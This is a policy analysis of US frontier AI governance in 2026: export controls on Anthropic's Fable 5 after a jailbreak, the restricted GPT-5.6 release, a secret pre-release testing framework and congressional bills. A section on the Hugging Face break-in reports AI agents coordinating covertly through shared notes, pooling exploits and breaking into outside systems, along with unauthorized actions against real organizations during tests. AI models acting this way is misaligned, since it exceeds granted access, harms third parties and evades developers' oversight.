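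The Demand Progress letter responds that this patchwork has not materialized, because states have deliberately written compatible laws. The three frontier laws support this claim, since they use the same computing threshold and impose nearly the same duties. They conflict mainly on the deadline for reporting incidents, and a company could comply everywhere by meeting the shortest one. The claim is weaker outside frontier safety, where Texas, Colorado and California have each regulated AI differently, and a small company selling in all three has more rules to track.

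### The sponsors' replies

In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so protection should not depend on where a person lives. Trahan acknowledged that the line between development and deployment is hard to write into law. She pointed out that other laws, including the European Union's AI Act, already distinguish between developers and deployers, and she invited critics to show where the language fails.

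She also defended the expiry date as a "forcing function". If the draft had passed in late 2026, preemption would have ended in December 2029 unless Congress renewed it. Trahan contrasted this with Section 230, a 1996 law that Congress never had to revisit, which protects internet platforms from liability for users' posts. The contrast is a good one because states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing in 2029, and companies that wanted preemption to continue would have to bargain for it. The displaced state laws would probably become enforceable again, since preemption doesn't repeal them.

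But the federal safety rules would expire at the same time as preemption, and Congress could renew preemption without them. AI could also change a lot in three years. Under section 121, a state that wanted to respond to another surprise like Mythos with rules on development would have to wait for Congress to act.

Trahan's office says states would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The confidential incident and audit reports would give state attorneys general more information than they have now, and with the power to sue, they might bring cases that a reluctant Justice Department would not. But according to the Washington Examiner, the federal government could freeze and override a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration friendly to the defendant could take over a case this way and settle it cheaply.

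Trahan's office compares the arrangement to the Clean Air Act, which also relies on both the federal and state governments. That law generally lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power plants. Under the draft, states could help enforce the federal rules on AI development but not add to them.

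## Has government review of new models been voluntary in practice?

Within a month of Trump signing the order, the government intervened in the release of new models by Anthropic and OpenAI. It put a binding restriction on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit its launch, which OpenAI did. Agencies had until August 1 to design the order's testing framework, so neither company had a settled process to follow.

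### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others tried to get around its safeguards.

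Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research, according to Gizmodo.

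At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not permanent residents. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

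Sources call this an export control, a ban on foreign users or a withdrawal of public access. Legally, it was an export control that required a license. It worked as a ban on foreign users because nobody had a license or time to get one. The government also left Anthropic no practical way to keep serving Americans, though it did not order the company to cut them off.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts David Sacks's claims that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when officials asked. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

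Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the examples from Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

Sacks is probably right that officials asked first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but it named the models it tested, while the government published nothing. Commerce also accepted a fix aimed at one technique, which seems modest if it was dealing with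 a cyber weapon.

### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the public lost access.

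In a June 30 letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, DW reports. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

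Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and take part in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The order asks developers to do much of this voluntarily. Some of the promises continued existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it made the new ones while under a license requirement.

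The June 30 letter ended that requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could then have given Mythos 5 to all its Glasswing partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access, so an informal restriction remained after the legal one ended.

### Did export law allow it?

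Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" notice. Such a notice privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports, and it takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department regularly uses these notices to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

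Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is a poor fit because the letter applied to a Canadian student as much as to a Russian intelligence officer, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

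A harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but doesn't see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely being able to access technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

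Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

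Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contained information needed to build hacking tools covered by export law. This avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter required a license for the models, not for particular answers. Model weights would be the easiest to control, but ordinary users never receive them, and in 2025 the administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that covered the weights.

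The House has also seen a gap in the law. In January, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such access.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter's text, called it novel and uncertain, which seems the better judgment as applied to ordinary customers. The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

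Even a sound export power would be a poor basis for reviewing every new model, because it concerns access by foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. That would have cut off a British hospital but not an American criminal with a jailbreak.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month before launch. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one headed by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science policy, then asked OpenAI to start with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes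 this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

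OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. But in a memo to staff, reported by The Information and quoted by Hiru News, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably franker because it was meant for employees.

OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, companies and people defending computer systems. It judged Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. It called the limited launch the quickest way to a general one while it worked with the administration on the order's framework.

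CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official objected to that description: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI scheduled the model's public launch for July 9, 13 days after its limited release.

### What was done under the order?

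| Step | Basis | Did it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Yes |
| List of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 | Exemption from the license requirement | Yes, until June 30 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request from two White House offices | No |
| CAISI's testing of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's cooperation | No |
| Anthropic's promise to join Gold Eagle | Section 2 of the order | No |

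The GPT-5.6 launch resembled the process in section 3 of the order. Officials got access to the model first, followed by selected partners and then the public. Choosing partners jointly with the government is one of the options the order tells agencies to offer developers. But the order gives officials no say over when a model goes on public sale. The two offices that made the request also do not lead the work on the framework, and there is no public evidence that the NSA had classified GPT-5.6 as a covered frontier model.

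The controls on Anthropic's models had even less to do with the order, since Commerce could have sent the same letter without it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the administration "reached past" the order for the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

### Was this licensing in fact?

The think tank essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argues that the order had really set up involuntary licensing. It cites the withdrawal of Fable and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as evidence. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

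The essay appears to be by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that developers have only a few months after release to earn back a model's cost before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. He adds that investors are funding enormous data centers on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world, not just to 100 approved customers. Ball's move to OpenAI, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, gives him a stake in the question, but his economic point is sound.

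*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, relies less on the order itself. It argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It says that after the controls on Anthropic, any request carried an implicit threat, and that OpenAI must have noticed. The article also warns that an administration acting in secret could show favoritism, either by giving new models to the Republican National Committee but not the Democrats before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor launch. These cases are hypothetical, but no published rule would have prevented them.

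The administration says that companies decide when to release their models and that all testing is voluntary. It told reporters that it had neither approved nor disapproved of OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. That overstates section 3(c), which only prevents agencies from using section 3 as authority for one.

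The denial is legally accurate for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI apparently could have launched it to everyone on June 26 without breaking any rule. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive a binding letter after, by the administration's account, refusing a request. Lutnick could have sent OpenAI a similar letter the same afternoon. OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether he would have. On June 15, Rozenshtein had noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

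"Licensing in fact" is therefore a fair description of what developers of the strongest models faced in June and early July 2026, but the order did not create it, and the threat came from export law. In one respect, the arrangement was worse for companies than ordinary licensing, which usually lets them read the requirements, apply, and appeal a refusal. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the order's framework either.

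In May, when Trump canceled the first signing, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) had warned that without an orderly process, the government would respond to the next alarming model with rules improvised under pressure. Trump signed the order a week later, but the alarm over Fable 5 came before agencies had built the process.

### Could the government make review mandatory?

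Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order cites no statute that would let Trump require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked such a statute. On this view, the promise not to create mandatory licensing did not limit Trump, because he had no power to create it.

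The controls on Anthropic came shortly after the article appeared, but they don't seem to disprove it. Commerce cited an export statute, and even its use against foreign customers was doubtful. The statute offers no obvious way to require testing before an American company sells a model to Americans. The Biden administration used another law, the Defense Production Act, to make AI companies disclose information, but Trump had not invoked it by July, according to Axios.

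*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also explains why large companies might accept a voluntary system. If they help choose who gets new models early, they can gain influence over the market and keep smaller competitors out. This argument explains the industry's mild reaction to the order better than it explains the events of June, when Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the restrictions they faced and asked for a predictable process.

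### Would the draft have changed anything?

If the draft had been law in June 2026, it probably would have neither authorized nor prevented these interventions. The section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website lists no power to approve or block a release and no change to export controls. Courts seldom read a new law as repealing an older one on a different subject unless it does so explicitly, so Commerce would probably have kept whatever power it had to send the June 12 letter. The White House could still have asked OpenAI to wait.

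The draft would have given the government other ways to respond if its safety duties had been in force and training Fable 5 had taken more than 10^26 operations. Amazon's jailbreak might then have counted as a critical safety incident, because the draft's definition includes failed safeguards. If so, Anthropic would have had to report it to CAISI, whose director could have ordered an extra audit.

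If Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, the attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. The government would have had to present evidence, and Anthropic could have responded to it. But Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, so a framework based on the same expectation would probably have allowed for one. An official who believed that Fable 5 was a cyber weapon would have found the court process too slow and used export law anyway.

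The draft would bar the government from basing regulation on information volunteered to CAISI, which might have limited the government a little. If OpenAI had refused to limit GPT-5.6, Commerce might have had trouble using CAISI's voluntary tests to justify a restriction. The ban would not have helped Anthropic, because the evidence against Fable 5 came from Amazon.

Obernolte, the draft's Republican sponsor, was unhappy with how Commerce had acted. On June 18, he and three other House members, including Lieu, who had opposed the draft, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had followed the public notice process in the export statute, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access. The draft would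 not have required Commerce to answer any of these questions before restricting a model.

Several critics wanted Congress to create a limited power to stop dangerous releases. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair process set by statute. The Center for American Progress proposed a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review.

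*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. Companies would get written notice, time to fix a problem, and an appeal. Officials would try narrower remedies first, such as blocking one behavior or limiting access to vetted users. Before restricting an American model, they would have to show that the same ability was not already available in foreign models or in models that anyone can download. If Anthropic's tests were right, Commerce could not have met that condition on June 12.

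Maldonado also wants Congress to write the order into law. That alone would not protect a company in Anthropic's position, because the order's process is voluntary and Commerce acted outside it. Congress would have to put the limits in export law as well.

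## What is known about the testing framework the order produced?

The administration says it finished the testing framework by the order's August 1, 2026, deadline, but it has not published the text. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on an August 4 White House meeting. A lawsuit over government records has since added some details about how officials have used the framework.

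### How officials wrote it

At the start of July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and access to new models. An announcement seemed possible within a week, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The talks went on for another month. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July.

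On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The three companies had given feedback on the draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more". An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

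The Office of the National Cyber Director met the companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some unnamed smaller companies. Google also attended, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Forlini could not tell whether the text was final, but it probably was, because the version the government later identified in the lawsuit is dated July 31.

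### What has leaked

Axios published the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on interviews with several people briefed on the meeting. The framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", which a person familiar with the briefing also told Nolan.

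The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) confirmed the exemption, so it is probably the most reliable of the leaked details.

The leaked definition doesn't quite match the order's, which depends on hacking ability alone. Suppose a small company finishes a closed model in 2027 that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. By then the model may be far behind the best ones and no longer state-of-the-art, but it would be just as dangerous to a hospital with unpatched computers. The order could cover this model, while the framework might not. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out. The framework could also be broader than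 the order in one way, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order doesn't cover. The leaked phrases may also be only a loose summary of the NSA's classified threshold.

During the review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. But the order calls for protection against insider leaks while the government has access, so the limits may apply to government staff. This second reading seems more likely, because a company would have a strong reason not to volunteer its best model if it lost the use of it for a month.

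Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix problems. Companies want to know much earlier whether a model will be covered, and under the order they should be able to ask during development. The leaks don't show how long officials would take to answer, or what happens if officials want more than 30 days.

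Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

### The exemption for open models

Much of the early reaction to the exemption was about China, because many of the best open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, which Chinese labs have little reason to do.

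The administration has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models. One was an executive order that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was the Entity List, a trade blacklist that could effectively cut off American access without a license. By early August, the administration had not settled on either.

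Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". That would be a minor problem if American companies felt free to decline a review, but they might not after the restrictions on Anthropic in June. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

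The exemption has a bigger practical effect on American developers of open models, who might have cooperated. Early review is arguably most useful for these models, since their release can't be undone. The order is also supposed to give defenders a head start, but if a company releases a strong open model without showing it to anyone first, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. The government could have promised not to restrict open models after release and still offered to test them beforehand.

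### The break-in at Hugging Face

Officials presented the framework weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton described the incident at the Black Hat security conference that same week, in a talk that Nolan summarizes. They traced it to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

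Besides the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Meta then disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, but it had not expected them to leave the test environment.

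These incidents made the government's secrecy harder to defend and raised doubts about whether the framework addresses the right danger. OpenAI's agents started coordinating while the company was still evaluating an unreleased model, so a government review just before launch could have come months too late to stop them. The order's benchmark also measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will attack someone without being told to. Government testers might notice such behavior and warn the developer, but nothing that has leaked suggests they are required to look for it.

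### Complaints about the secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the testing framework, so many observers expected to be able to read it. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government doesn't have to publish everything unclassified, but that isn't a reason to keep this framework private.

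Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter regulation, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Trahan said oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the rules to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The Center for American Progress reports that several senators had also written to the administration for information.

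Smaller labs and developers of open models also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model, or what it would mean if they did. Others in the industry think the exemption helps companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles.

A start-up selling a chatbot to consumers may be glad to skip a month of review, while one selling to banks may lose a contract to a competitor that can say the government tested its model. Secrecy makes the bank supplier's problem worse, because it can't show a bank that the framework excludes its model for being open rather than unsafe. Some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, but that only partly answers the complaint because, as Stan notes, officials largely left open-source developers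 out of the preview.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests that the government handle the framework as it handles export controls, by publishing the rules but not the tests. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies know when export controls apply, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. The equivalent for AI would be a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

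De Mooy also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, and report each year how many models it reviewed and with what results. If the 30 days ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. None of this would reveal how to pass or cheat the NSA's benchmark. Enforcement would be weak because an administration could ignore its own published rules and nobody could sue under the order.

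### What the records lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group supports testing frontier models but argues that officials could use a secret process to favor some companies and punish others.

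The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the choice of trusted partners, and the terms for joining Gold Eagle. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused on October 30 to release anything further, despite an agreement with the group the month before. The government did provide an index of the 30 records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*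 (2026) summarizes.

| Withheld record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 pages in total | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

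The national security exemption applies only to classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The government also says it can't separate out any part of the seven pages for release. That is hard to believe about the sentence on open models, which people briefed on the meeting had already described to reporters.

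In the 28 messages, the government explained that it had drawn its list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that a developer proposes customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. That process fits Sam Altman's June memo to OpenAI's staff, which described approval "customer by customer", better than it fits the White House's public position that companies need no permission.

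The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so some of the messages come from the improvised process that preceded the framework. Officials say these early messages also concerned a "covered model", but they may have applied the term in hindsight. The later messages show that officials were still clearing partners after the framework was complete.

The only record the government offered on legal authority is the draft order from May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing, and it predates both the final order and the framework. Officials need little legal authority to test a model that a company volunteers, but they would need more to stop the company from giving the model to a customer they had not cleared. The index contains nothing described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

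### The position by December

The framework's text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and no public version had appeared by early December. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's refusal to release it.

The government has not named the companies taking part. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. No signed agreement is public, so it isn't clear whether any of them promised to submit every covered model or only to consider doing so.

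There is also little public evidence about particular models. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that was before the framework existed. The messages in the index end on September 17, around the time the two sides agreed on what to search for, so they can't show whether the government reviewed models released later in the autumn, or whether it ever asked for changes.

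In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed three unanswered questions about the framework: which models it covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks partly answer the first two. The third matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If foreign testers count as trusted partners, they might have to wait until the American review ends and officials clear them. Britain could then get models too late to influence their safeguards, even though its testers may find problems that the Americans miss.

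The American testers' independence is now in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is still formally part of the Commerce Department. It had tested GPT-5.6 and the repaired safeguards on Fable 5 that summer. Closer contact could help the White House act quickly on a dangerous finding, but could also make it harder for testers to report results the president's advisers don't want to hear.

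## What became of the draft after June 2026?

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the 269-page draft. On July 23, seven weeks after releasing it, they introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In November, Trahan outlined a revised version without Obernolte. By early December, other lawmakers had proposed two stricter bills, but Congress had passed none of these proposals.

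### The July bill

Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined sponsors Obernolte and Trahan on the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions".

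The draft's titles on education, work, cybersecurity and voluntary testing are gone. Two of the lost sections would have supported the order. One would have renewed the information-sharing law that Gold Eagle relies on, and the other would have set up a program to test volunteered models for biological dangers as well as hacking. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions neither the order nor its testing framework.

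| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 computing operations | Same |
| Basic reporting duties | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue | All frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
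| Licensed auditor | Same companies, every six months | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, on an ongoing basis |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Power to stop a model | None for agencies | Temporary emergency orders |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | Same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
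| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws | Displaces laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting |

The new tiers partly close the draft's gap for rich laboratories with no products. Any company that passed the computing threshold would now have to publish a report when it deployed the model and tell the government about serious incidents. But the higher tiers apply only to companies with both enough revenue and enough spending. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that critics used as their example, could spend $3 billion on training without needing a safety framework or an audit until it had taken in more than $50 million over three years.

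Fewer companies would need a licensed auditor under the July bill. The June draft would have required one for the company that owns Birch, the invented model above the computing threshold, which has $2 billion in annual revenue. The company's three-year revenue of $6 billion would pass the July bill's revenue test, but if it had spent only $4 billion on AI in that time, it would be in the middle tier and need just a yearly compliance audit. That audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while a licensed auditor also judges whether the framework is good enough. Franklin defended the tiers by saying that not every AI developer should face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

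Alder, the invented model that hacks very well but took less computing power to train, would still not be covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also makes this gap harder to close because it lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. Oddly, the same passage directs the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below it.

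### Risks, incidents and auditors

The July bill changes the definition of catastrophic risk. It restores the state laws' condition that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, and it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone make. Unlike the June draft, it would therefore cover a gang that approves each step of a hacking attack, if the attack were destructive enough. This brings the bill closer to the order's concern with hacking.

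The sponsors also rewrote the list of critical safety incidents. A failed safeguard no longer counts on its own. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 might have been reportable under the draft, but it probably would not be under the July bill, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic did not lose control of the model. A developer would also now have to report any case in which a model deceived it to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke deception and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

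The July bill would require companies to publish their yearly compliance audits, with sensitive passages removed, whereas the draft kept the auditors' reports confidential.

The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if a model the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This should discourage auditors from going easy on clients, as critics of the June draft had feared they would. The bill is less clear about what would happen to the developer. It requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but these may be meant for auditors, since developers have no such license.

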